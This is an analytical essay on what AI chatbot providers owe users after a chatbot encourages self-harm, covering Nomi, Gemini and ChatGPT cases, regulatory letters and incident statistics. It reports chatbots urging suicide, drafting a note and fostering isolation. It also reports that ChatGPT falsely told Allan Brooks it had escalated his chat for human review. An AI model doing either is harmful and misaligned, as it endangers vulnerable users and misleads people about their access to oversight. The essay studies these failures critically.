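# What AI providers owe users after a chatbot encourages self-harm

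## What can go wrong, who is affected and what a provider could owe

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and many users soon began discussing their personal problems with it. Other companies, including Replika and Character.AI, offer companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Some people who talk to these programs have suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending their life, with or without a plan. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct these users to professional help. But chatbots have sometimes told users to die, agreed that death was the right choice, or helped them prepare for suicide.

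Most public debate is about how to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm. How a provider should respond afterwards is a separate question. It might have to find out that it happened, tell the user, apologize, offer help and get in touch again a week later. It might also owe something to people who never used the chatbot.

### What counts as an incident

Self-harm-encouraging content is chatbot output that urges, approves of or helps plan suicide or self-injury, or that gives methods. A chatbot urges suicide if it tells a user who sees no reason to go on that he should go through with it. It approves of suicide if a user writes that her family would be better off without her and it calls this a brave and reasonable decision. A chatbot that helps someone settle on a date and word a farewell note is helping to plan suicide, even if its tone is neutral.

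Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten popular chatbots. Several urged him to kill himself. In another case, a chatbot called a college student a "burden on society" and told him to "please die".

An incident is a single occasion when a chatbot gave a user content that encourages self-harm, whether or not physical injury followed. Calling it an incident makes no claim about how the content affected the user. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a transcript that shows what the chatbot wrote may not show why a person died.

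Failing to offer help is a different fault from encouraging self-harm. A chatbot that changes the subject, or sympathises but leaves out a helpline number, fails the user without encouraging them to hurt themselves. On most moral views, someone who fails to help owes less afterwards than someone who contributed to the harm. The two faults can be hard to separate. Psychiatric Times lists, among missed cues, a chatbot that gave information relevant to a method to someone who had just expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot may only have failed to connect two messages, but the user still received help with a plan, so the case belongs with the incidents rather than the failures to help.

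Zhu, Qian and Yan (2026), in *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm*, describe harder cases. A person may hope for permission to go on self-injuring and take a calm, accepting reply as that permission. A conversation about why someone self-injures may also drift into detail about how, without any single message that a keyword filter would catch. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own on how often either happens. If its argument is right, reviewers need to read whole conversations, because checking replies one at a time will miss some incidents.

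Zhu and colleagues also distinguish suicidal behaviour from self-injury without suicidal intent, which affects roughly 17–18% of adolescents worldwide. It is an incident if a chatbot encourages either, but the right response may differ. Someone who self-injures to manage overwhelming feelings may not be in immediate danger of death, although self-injury does predict later suicide attempts.

### Why prevention does not settle the matter

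Much of what OpenAI has published on the subject concerns prevention. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time so that ChatGPT can use them to interpret later requests. In internal tests on difficult suicide and self-harm cases, the updates to ChatGPT improved the rate of safe replies by 50% within long conversations and, with ChatGPT's default model at the time, by 39% across separate conversations.

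All of that concerns future replies. The announcement contains nothing for users who had already received a bad reply from ChatGPT. Someone who closed the app in March is not helped by a better model in May.

A provider could also have taken every reasonable precaution and still have duties once it learns what its chatbot wrote, just as a driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of her own still has to stop. A careless provider whose chatbot happens never to encourage self-harm has still failed at prevention, but it has no affected user to make amends to.

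### Who owes, and to whom

The provider is the company that offers the chatbot to the user, whether or not it built the underlying model. Often the provider is an app company that pays another firm for access to a model and adds a name, a personality and a subscription. The app company then holds the user's account, contact details and usually the conversation log, so it is the one that can contact the user. The model's builder may not know who the user is, but it can retrain the model and may be the only party that knows which other apps use it.

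A sensible division gives each company the duties it is able to carry out. The provider is accountable to the user, and the builder is responsible for correcting the model and warning the other companies that use it. Neither can do its part unless the app company reports the incident.

European law divides the parties differently, into the "provider", which develops a system or model, and the "deployer", an organisation that uses it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU's AI Act requires both to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but requires only the provider to report those involving general-purpose models that the Act treats as a systemic risk.

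The user has the first claim on the provider. They may be unharmed, in immediate danger, or unaware that the reply was a malfunction. If the user has died, the family has a different claim. They took no part in the conversation and may be unable to open the account, but they want to know what happened. Other users of the same model have an interest in the fault because it could affect them too. The public, including regulators and researchers, needs enough information to judge whether the product is safe.

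These claims can conflict. An adult who survives a crisis may not want her parents to read what she wrote, and that wish might still deserve respect if she had died.

### Five candidate duties

A company has to detect an incident before it can respond to it. According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

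Automated review has since made it feasible to check conversations on a large scale. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that examine millions of conversations for misbehaviour by the model, quote the evidence and note the apparent effect on the user. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults the judges found, so any scheme that waits for complaints could miss them.

By apologising, a company acknowledges that the chatbot's reply was wrong and accepts responsibility for it. Chatbots routinely apologise for wrong dates and broken code, and they can just as easily generate an apology for encouraging self-harm. It is doubtful that such an apology commits the company to anything if nobody there knows the chatbot made it.

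Crisis resources are helpline numbers, emergency contacts and other sources of immediate human help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory elsewhere. ChatGPT makes these referrals in response to what the user writes. If a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, the referral would have to be triggered by what the chatbot wrote, and the user would have some reason to distrust advice from the same source.

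Follow-up contact means a planned message or call in the days or months after a crisis. It is the most intrusive of the five, because the user learns from it that somebody has looked at a conversation they may have thought private.

Disclosure means telling the affected person, the family, a regulator or the public that an incident happened and what the company found. It is separate from apology, since a company can do either without the other.

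### Why a provider would owe anything

The most direct reason a provider could owe something is that it caused or contributed to harm. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argues in *Moral Repair* (2006) that wrongdoing not only injures victims but also damages their trust that others accept certain standards and will hold each other to them. Repair therefore requires someone to acknowledge the wrong, take responsibility and make amends. Silence from those responsible can harm the victim again. This helps explain why a family might want an account of what happened even when they are offered money.

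Walker's account applies imperfectly to chatbots, since it concerns people who wrong one another and a language model is not a wrongdoer in that sense. The company is the better candidate, because its staff chose how to train the model, when to release it and what to monitor. If those choices were all defensible, it is less clear that there was a wrong to repair, though a person was still harmed.

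The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do not depend on that kind of blame. Under Principle 22, a business that finds it has caused or contributed to a human rights harm should provide for a remedy or cooperate in one. Under the commentary, a business linked to the harm only through a partner's conduct need not supply the remedy itself, though it may help. A model builder has a weak case for claiming that lesser role when the content came from its own model with little alteration, though builders will be tempted to claim it.

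Under Principle 31, an effective complaints procedure outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and the company should learn from it. A procedure that a company runs itself should also be based on dialogue with the people it serves. For a user who reports a chatbot, predictability would mean knowing who will look at the report, by when, and what the possible outcomes are. The Principles are not binding law, and Principle 22 applies only to harm that companies "identify", so a company that never looks may never fall under it. Other parts of the Principles ask companies to look for harm, which again raises the question of detection.

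Professional ethics is a narrower ground for a duty. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, those responsible for unintended harm should undo or mitigate it as far as possible. Medical codes are stricter, but they cover what clinicians owe their patients. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on ChatGPT's replies in 2025, and this did not make ChatGPT's users their patients. The last ground is law, which includes liability for defective products, the post-sale duty to warn (a seller's duty to tell existing users of a danger discovered after the sale) and newer statutes on companion chatbots.

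Some duties require more proof of causation than others. Compensation for a death plausibly requires evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, which may take years to gather. But a provider can establish in an afternoon what the chatbot wrote, and that is enough to justify offering help and telling the user that the reply was wrong.

In a Psychiatric Times article, Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins, apply the medical term "iatrogenic harm" to chatbots. The term means harm caused by the treatment or the helper rather than the original illness, such as an infection that a patient picks up on the ward. They argue that companies built chatbots to maximise engagement, which makes the chatbots agree with users who most need contradiction. They want chatbots to be monitored the way new drugs are once on the market, with public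 reporting of all adverse effects. They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. It comes from searches of academic databases and the press between November 2024 and July 2025 and mixes real events with stress tests, so it can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

The word "iatrogenic" fits how people use chatbots better than it fits the products themselves. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. Yet they also cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. The word describes the position of a user who asked for help and was harmed. It is misleading if readers take it to mean that the provider already has a clinic's duties, training or records, or that the chatbot's part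 in an injury is beyond dispute.

### How many people, and how many incidents

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, the number given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement has no newer estimate, and Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by that month.

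The estimate describes what users wrote, not harmful incidents, and a user in despair may have received an excellent answer. OpenAI gave mainly relative figures for the answers themselves. It estimated that the rate of replies on suicide and self-harm that did not fully comply with its standards fell by 65%, but it did not state the starting rate. It also reported 91% compliance on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 77% for the earlier version of the same model. A reply can fall short of those standards without encouraging self-harm, and clinicians who rated such replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

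OpenAI also warns that rare events are hard to detect. Suppose a classifier, a program that labels messages, catches 99% of the users who show suicidal signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million users, 1,500 show the signs. The classifier would flag 1,485 of them, along with nearly 10,000 people who don't. If a provider wrote to everyone flagged, most of the messages would go to the wrong people, so somebody has to check the flags before any message goes out.

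Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in a calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal ideation or self-harm and the system encourages it or fails to discourage it. They estimated harm and exposure separately, because a rising number of harmful replies may only mean that more people use chatbots. They searched two collections of news reports, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and built their own estimate from OpenAI's percentages and figures on web traffic.

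| What Mengesha and colleagues counted or estimated | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated US conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations where the system encouraged or failed to discourage | 2.4 million | 4 million |

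The gap between the third row and the last is the main finding for anyone who hopes to learn about incidents from newspapers. Even the raw matches are misleading, because only six of the twelve 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database were individual cases. Three were safety tests and three were composite stories about the problem in general. Two of the composite stories raised the assessed number of harms from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

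The estimates in the millions need just as much caution. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They derived those rates from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which OpenAI chose because the model was likely to fail on them. OpenAI stated that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so applying them to every conversation on the subject probably makes the totals much too high. The totals also include replies that only failed to discourage self-harm, which are not incidents in the sense used here.

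The trend is more reliable than the level because a constant error would largely cancel out when comparing rates over time. Bad replies per relevant conversation fell by almost half, but the number of these conversations tripled, so the total number of bad replies still rose. The framework's label for this pattern is "mitigating", which had a 58.6% probability in its simulation.

Mengesha and colleagues had no public source from which to count the conversations directly. They had to treat ChatGPT as typical of every chatbot and teenagers as typical of all users. However, companion platforms are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent cases. Most bad replies never become news because no physical injury follows. Providers could produce a better count from the logs they hold.

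### What the record shows companies doing

Public records cover responses somewhat better. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries about AI failures of every kind from three repositories, with each entry represented by one news article. A language model extracted any actions that the article said were taken after the failure. It found none in 2,803 entries and sorted 6,893 of the rest into eight categories and 32 subcategories. Four of the categories come from an earlier taxonomy: governance, technical controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. The four new ones cover restrictions on a product, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial.

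Investigation of the incident was the most common of the 32 subcategories, appearing in about a third of the classified entries. The broader category of legal and regulatory action, which combines a subcategory for courts and police with one for regulators and governments, appeared in 33.5–44.6% of entries, depending on the repository. Denial appeared in only 3.3–4.4%. Popchanovska and colleagues expect that figure to be an undercount, and news outlets are more likely to report an open refusal than an unanswered email. Lawsuits are also newsworthy, so news coverage inflates their share. The labels record what companies announced, with no check on whether the companies followed through or whether the measures helped. The sorting held up reasonably well, since the model agreed with each of two human annotators more closely than they agreed with each other.

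The scheme clearly has categories for two of the five duties, detection and public disclosure, but no separate category for apologizing to the person harmed or getting back in touch with them. Support for victims shares a subcategory with staff training and the hiring of safety personnel. The example given there is Character.AI, which announced new safety hires after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The totals therefore don't show how many companies offered a harmed user anything.

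Popchanovska and colleagues trace one group of cases on harmful outputs to vulnerable users. The group combines the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, with a campaign group's test in which researchers posed as vulnerable adolescents. Under the reported restrictions, ChatGPT would help users reflect on personal problems instead of answering directly, and would remind them to take breaks. The article reporting these restrictions presented them as a response to wider criticism, not to the test. OpenAI also said it was working on easier access to emergency services, links to trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers, which Popchanovska and colleagues record as "announced only". The last entry is the parents' lawsuit, with no ruling or payment reported.

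Every company action in that trace changes the product to benefit future users. The trace contains no apology to the family, no offer of help and no explanation of what went wrong. Any private letter to the parents would appear in the data only if a journalist had learned of it.

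## Nomi: a user reports the chatbot and the company defends it

Glimpse AI, a small self-funded company, makes Nomi, a companion chatbot app whose users choose their companion's personality and relationship to them. In January 2025, a Nomi chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself. The user, who was in no danger, kept screenshots and reported the incident to the company. Guo (2025) described the case in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, published in MIT Technology Review. The record is unusually full for a complaint about a chatbot, but most of it comes from the user because Glimpse AI left many of Guo's questions unanswered.

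### The complaint and the reply

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old from Minnesota, has a podcast in which he performs his conversations with chatbots, often after steering them into absurd situations. He had spent five months talking to Erin, a Nomi companion he had set up as a girlfriend. He made up a plot in which another woman shot Erin dead, then told the chatbot to keep talking to him from the afterlife. When he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, the chatbot agreed that he should. He made clear that this meant killing himself, and it still agreed and gave methods. He then asked for encouragement, saying his courage was failing, and it told him to kill himself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1041* dates the incident to 21 January.

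Nowatzki posted screenshots on Nomi's Discord server, a group chat for the app's users. A volunteer moderator took the post down because of its subject and suggested a support ticket. That was reasonable, since the screenshots named methods and some users may have been vulnerable. In the ticket, Nowatzki asked for a "hard stop" whenever suicide came up, or at least a notice on each reply with the 988 crisis line number. A support specialist answered that the company cared about suicide awareness but did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". Nowatzki wrote back that the bots had no thoughts or feelings and nothing was wrong with censoring them. He got no reply, and he lost access to the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

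In early February he tried again with a new companion, Crystal. He left every setting on default to see whether the strange plot or Erin's personality settings had caused the first result. By his account, Crystal recommended methods within six prompts once he talked about despair and suicidal thoughts. He had also turned on a feature that lets companions message users who are away from the app, and the next day he found two messages. The first, sent that morning, supported his plan and told him to kill himself. The second called him brave and told him not to second-guess himself.

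### The company's defence

Glimpse AI told Guo that blocking words and refusing whole subjects also have severe consequences, and that it preferred to teach its model to listen and care about the user. It added that malicious users could still get around the model's "prosocial instincts", and that it welcomed reports of such weaknesses.

There is good reason to be cautious about blocking conversations about suicide. Someone who admits to wanting to die and gets a canned refusal may decide not to tell anyone else. A filter that reacts to the word "suicide" would also cut off a widow talking about her husband's suicide. ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025) quotes a statement by Glimpse AI's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, that "countless users" had described how Nomi helped them with mental health challenges, trauma and discrimination. He gave no figures, but many people plausibly value an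 app that will talk about anything.

The point about provocation also has some merit, because Nowatzki built the scenario. Even Harrison Dupré, whose article *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself* is highly critical, concedes that Nowatzki seems to have introduced the violence. People who write dark fiction with a chatbot get dark replies because they ask for them, and a murdered girlfriend talking from the afterlife is far from ordinary use.

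But the argument against blocking applies only to the hard stop Nowatzki asked for. Nowatzki also asked for a helpline notice, which blocks nothing, whether or not such notices work. The argument also leaves out the difference between filtering what users write and filtering what the chatbot writes. A company can let people say anything they like about suicide and still hold back a reply that urges them to go through with it.

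The default-settings test weakens the argument about provocation, because this time Nowatzki used no ghost story or custom personality. He was still testing the chatbot, and one man's count of six prompts can't show how often this happens. But he expressed despair and suicidal thoughts, as a user at risk would. The software had no reliable way to tell him from such a user, so it needed to reply as though he meant it.

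Earlier complaints make it less likely that Nowatzki's case was a fluke. Guo found that several users had posted on Nomi's Discord server about their chatbots discussing suicide. In November 2023, one wrote that a companion had joined a suicide pact and promised to kill the user first if the user couldn't go through with it, but had backed down when pressed. The user did not respond to Guo, so the account is unconfirmed. Still, the post appeared on the company's server fourteen months before Nowatzki's ticket, and Glimpse AI did not directly answer Guo's questions about how it had responded to such reports.

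The unprompted messages are the hardest part to defend. Nowatzki had raised the subject the day before and had chosen to turn on the feature that sends such messages. (eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, also describes the feature as optional.) But he was away from the app when the messages arrived, so he wasn't pressing the chatbot for anything. The company did not respond when Guo asked about the messages.

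### What a report channel needs

A person answered Nowatzki's report, but nothing in the correspondence suggests that the ticket reached anyone who could change the model or his account settings. Getting it to such a person should have been easy in a company that small. In eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Glimpse AI reported seven staff in September 2025. None of them worked specifically on safety, though the company stated that staff spent some time on it. With a team that size, the more likely problem is that no one was responsible for handling safety complaints.

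A useful answer would tell the user whether the company considers the chatbot's reply acceptable, what the company will do and by when. In its answer to Nowatzki, the support team defended the chatbot's freedom of expression but didn't say what it would do or when. A promise to investigate isn't enough either. After a complaint about ChatGPT, OpenAI promised a review but reported no result.

In December 2025 a coalition of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Nomi AI, Google and eleven other recipients, asking companies to set up clear complaint channels with an anonymous option and to test that the channels work. They also asked companies to keep a public log of incidents and to publish complaint statistics and a response time, suggesting 24 hours for high-risk outputs. They wanted companies to directly notify users whom they had exposed to potentially harmful outputs. The letter is about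 "sycophantic and delusional outputs", but its definition of sycophancy includes urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, which is broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages a suicide plan. The requests are not binding, although the Attorneys General warn that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking state law.

Anonymity would protect people who report, but it would also prevent a company from replying to them or changing their account settings. One compromise is to hide the reporter's name from moderators and other users while keeping the link to the account.

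Nowatzki's week-long suspension from the Discord server shows why people who report incidents need protection. The suspension may have had an innocent explanation, such as a rule against graphic posts, but without an explanation it looked like a punishment for complaining. A more isolated user could have lost touch with the only people who knew about the companion, just after the companion had told that user to die. Moderators need to be able to remove posts that describe suicide methods, but they should not suspend someone for reporting an incident, and they should give a reason for any suspension. A company that says it welcomes reports from people who test its product has particular reason to follow these rules.

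Counts of user reports are easy to misread. eSafety asked four AI companion companies how many user reports they had received worldwide between July and September 2025 and confirmed as breaches of their terms of service. For self-harm, Character.AI reported 642 and Nomi reported 2. According to Guo's article, Character.AI had 51 million downloads and Nomi had 120,000, so Nomi's rate was slightly higher, at about 17 reports per million downloads compared with 13. Two reports are too few to draw any conclusion about the app's safety. Nomi's terms at the time also did not specifically prohibit using it to generate instruction in self-harm or suicide, so staff may have had no rule under which to confirm a complaint like Nowatzki's.

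### Stopping the automatic messages

Most of a company's response to a report can wait a few hours for someone to read it, but stopping the companion's automatic messages can't. If a user sensibly closes the app after a bad conversation, a message from the same companion the next morning pulls them back in, so even the 24-hour response that the attorneys general suggested could come too late.

The software should therefore suspend companion-initiated messages as soon as a user reports an incident or the provider's classifier flags one. The suspension has to cover the whole account, because Erin and Crystal were separate companions and suspending only Erin's messages in January would not have stopped Crystal's in February. The suspension also shouldn't depend on the user finding the right setting, which is a lot to ask of someone in a crisis.

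The company can pause the chatbot's messages before anyone has checked the report, because if the report turns out to be a joke, the user only misses a few chatty messages. Calling the user's family on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. The one serious objection to a pause is that sudden silence could feel like abandonment to someone attached to their companion. A short note from the company, explaining that the messages are paused and how to reach a human, would probably help.

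### Google's answer after "please die"

Two months before Nowatzki's first ticket, Google responded publicly to a similar problem. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about older people when it told him to "please die". According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply "non-sensical", acknowledged that it violated company policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. In a statement in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google added that it was working to stop the conversation from being shared further or continued while it investigated.

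Closing that conversation was a good precaution. Chatbots base each reply on the conversation so far, so one that has gone wrong can easily get worse. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes screenshots in which a user objected to the message and Gemini next generated a draft stating that it would be best for everyone if the user died. Google maintained that the incident was isolated, which fits the screenshots only if they came from the same shared conversation.

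Google, too, suspected provocation and could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit its chatbot's reply, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'*, but it still called the reply a violation. Glimpse AI could also have called Nomi's replies a violation before it knew the cause.

Google did less for Reddy himself. Its published statements don't apologize to him or explain the cause, and they call the message "non-sensical" even though its meaning was clear. In CBS News Detroit's *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, Reddy said that he had trouble sleeping in the following days and felt "a sort of post-traumatic stress". None of this coverage mentions Google contacting him, though a private message could have gone unreported. A reply to the national press is also a poor guide to how a company treats complaints that journalists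 haven't heard about.

It is unclear how much Google's fix covered. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide. The suit alleges that Gavalas called the chatbot his wife and went on real-world missions to secure a body for it. The relationship it describes is very different from a homework session.

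### Nomi since the complaint

The Australian youth programme triple j hack later heard, during an investigation, that chatbots including Nomi and ChatGPT had encouraged young Australians to take their own lives. Glimpse AI responded that it had improved its core AI and took its responsibilities to users very seriously. In September 2025 ABC published a test by another user, an IT professional named Samuel McCarthy. He gave a Nomi companion an interest in violence, posed as a 15-year-old and recorded it encouraging him to kill his father. This time the company did not respond to the programme. McCarthy's test has the same weakness as Nowatzki's conversation with Erin, because he had set the chatbot up for violence.

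In October 2025 the regulator eSafety sent legal notices to Glimpse AI and three other AI companion companies, requiring them to explain how they protected children. The answers, which eSafety published in March 2026, showed that Nomi had not directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. Nomi had not checked prompts for self-harm on half of its models, including its proprietary one.

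Glimpse AI also said it held back models that failed its self-harm tests and, some time after September 2025, gave every companion a hidden, permanent instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. The instruction came at least eight months after Nowatzki's ticket. It is the closest measure to the hard stop he had asked for, though a model can fail to follow an instruction, especially in a long role-play. eSafety did not test any of the companies' claims.

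Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took full effect in March 2026. According to eSafety, they require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental health information, and a company that breaches a direction to comply may face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Australia's wider online safety codes and standards also call for clear ways to report problems and seek help. Glimpse AI has promised further age checks, which would have made no difference to Nowatzki, who was 46. Nomi remains on Apple's App Store with an 18+ rating.

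## Viktoria and ChatGPT: a promised review with no reported result

Glimpse AI defended its chatbot when Nowatzki complained, but OpenAI responded to a July 2025 complaint about ChatGPT by condemning the messages and promising to investigate. The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* reported the case that November, using transcripts and an interview with the user, a young woman named Viktoria who, unlike Nowatzki, was in real danger.

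### The conversation and the complaint

Viktoria moved from Ukraine to Poland with her mother, Svitlana, at 17, after Russia invaded in 2022. By the summer of 2025 she was 20 and talking to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day. Her mental health worsened, she spent time in hospital and she lost her job. The hospital discharged her without access to a psychiatrist, and in July she began discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

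ChatGPT assessed the place and method Viktoria had in mind. It drafted a suicide note for her even though she said she did not want to leave one. It also told her that if she chose death, it would stay with her to the end, "without judging". It wrote that it must not describe methods, so some of its safety training was still having an effect. But it urged her to keep writing to it and gave her no emergency number, did not recommend professional help and never suggested that she talk to her mother.

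Viktoria told the BBC that she felt worse as soon as she read the messages and that they brought her closer to suicide. She did not act on them. She showed them to her mother and then agreed to see a psychiatrist. By November she was receiving medical help and said her health had improved.

Svitlana complained to OpenAI's support team, which called the messages "absolutely unacceptable" and a violation of the company's safety standards. The team promised an "urgent safety review" that might take several days or weeks. Four months later, OpenAI had not told the family of any findings, and it did not answer the BBC's questions about what the review had shown. No result seems to have become public by early December 2026, though OpenAI may have written to the family privately.

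### What a full answer would have contained

| Part of a full answer | What the BBC reported |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Support called the messages unacceptable and a violation |
| Explanation | None to the family; a press statement mentioned "an earlier version" of ChatGPT |
| Help for Viktoria | None mentioned |
| Named contact | None mentioned |
| Date | "Several days or weeks" |
| Result | None after four months |

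The BBC quoted only parts of the support team's reply, so OpenAI may have offered help or named a contact without the article mentioning it. The lack of a result from the review is more certain because the BBC reported it directly.

OpenAI did well to call the messages wrong without waiting to learn why ChatGPT had written them. Hospitals have much more evidence than chatbot companies about whether an apology would also have helped the family.

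The promised timescale was too vague to hold anyone to. A company often can't know how long an investigation will take, but it can promise to write again in two weeks with an update on what remains to be done. It also needs to make someone responsible for sending that update.

The phrase "an earlier version" was not enough of an explanation. Viktoria's conversations were long, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long chats. The conversations were also in Russian, and the safeguards may have worked less well in Russian than in English. OpenAI could have replayed parts of the transcript to test whether length or language contributed. The family would also reasonably want to know whether a classifier had flagged the conversation in July and whether any employee had seen it before Svitlana wrote. If OpenAI could not find the cause, it could have said so.

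Help was the most urgent thing OpenAI owed Viktoria, and the easiest to provide. She was suicidal and had left hospital without a psychiatrist when the company's support team was writing to her mother. The team could have sent information about Polish crisis services and offered to put a trained person in touch with Viktoria, if she wanted that, without waiting for the outcome of any review.

OpenAI might have had two respectable reasons for not reporting its findings. Viktoria was an adult, so the company may have hesitated to discuss her conversations with her mother. It could have solved that by writing to Viktoria or asking for her consent. Its lawyers may also have worried that a written finding would become evidence in a lawsuit, since Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August. That worry might explain a carefully worded result, but it is a poor reason for reporting nothing after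 promising a review.

### What happened when other people read the messages

Viktoria's mother learned from the transcript how much danger her daughter was in, and Viktoria accepted psychiatric care. One case can't show that sharing the messages caused her improvement, and Viktoria also credited the support of her Polish friends. Still, ChatGPT had never suggested showing the messages to anyone.

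The BBC also asked Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, about the messages. He noticed both the apparent advice on how to die and ChatGPT's encouragement of an exclusive relationship that pushed family and other support aside. A reviewer who checked only for information about methods would have missed the second problem. It would matter to a clinician planning Viktoria's care, because Viktoria might return to the chatbot for company.

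A provider could therefore offer an affected user a copy of the conversation to take to a doctor or someone they trust. It should not email the whole transcript to someone in crisis, because they would then have the method and the encouragement in their inbox. A short summary for the clinician, with the full text available on request, would carry less risk.

### The report ChatGPT said it had made

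Svitlana reached human staff, but a user who asks the chatbot to pass on a complaint may reach nobody. The best-documented example is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who came to believe in May 2025, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. His case involved delusions rather than self-harm, so it isn't an incident in the sense used here, but a suicidal user could also fail to reach anyone.

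*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an analysis of Brooks's chats by Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years. Once Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It answered that it would escalate the conversation immediately, and later that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the chat for human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true, and ChatGPT could not start a human review. According to *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore), it also could not see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat.

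Adler knew OpenAI's systems well, but he found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed it had not. An ordinary user could not have worked that out from the conversation.

Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff and described the psychological harm. Adler found the answers largely generic or misdirected. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that it took several emails to reach a person, and quotes that person as admitting that Brooks's experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". If the quotation is accurate, someone at OpenAI understood the problem. But by Adler's account, support did not pass the case to the Trust and Safety team, which could have investigated it.

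ChatGPT made these false claims because a language model generates text that fits the conversation so far. After a user demands a report, a confirmation fits well, and after the user demands proof, a more detailed confirmation fits even better. The model can produce either without being connected to software that sends reports.

A chatbot must not make such a claim because the user may act on it. Someone who believes a safety team has the case will probably stop looking for another way to report it, so the company never learns of the incident. A suicidal user might wait for a call that nobody will make. Another might fear that the police are coming and stop confiding in anyone. If the company does write later, a user who has discovered the deception has good reason to doubt the message.

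Training the model to tell users that it can't file reports and to give them a working link would fix most of this. A company could also let the chatbot file real reports. The app should then display the confirmation and reference number separately from the chatbot's text, because the model could invent those just as it can invent a review.

According to OpenAI's help page on reporting content, a user can press the thumbs-down button under a message and choose "Safety or Legal concern", or fill in a web form. The page does not list asking ChatGPT to report itself as an option. It gives no deadline and does not mention any reply to the person who reports. The web form is more useful for a parent, who may have screenshots but no access to the account.

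### Who can demand the record

Viktoria already had her conversations, since ChatGPT users can read and export them, but she lacked OpenAI's own records. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company normally has one month to comply and can take two more for complex requests. If Viktoria had requested her data when her mother complained in July, the longest deadline would have passed by the end of October.

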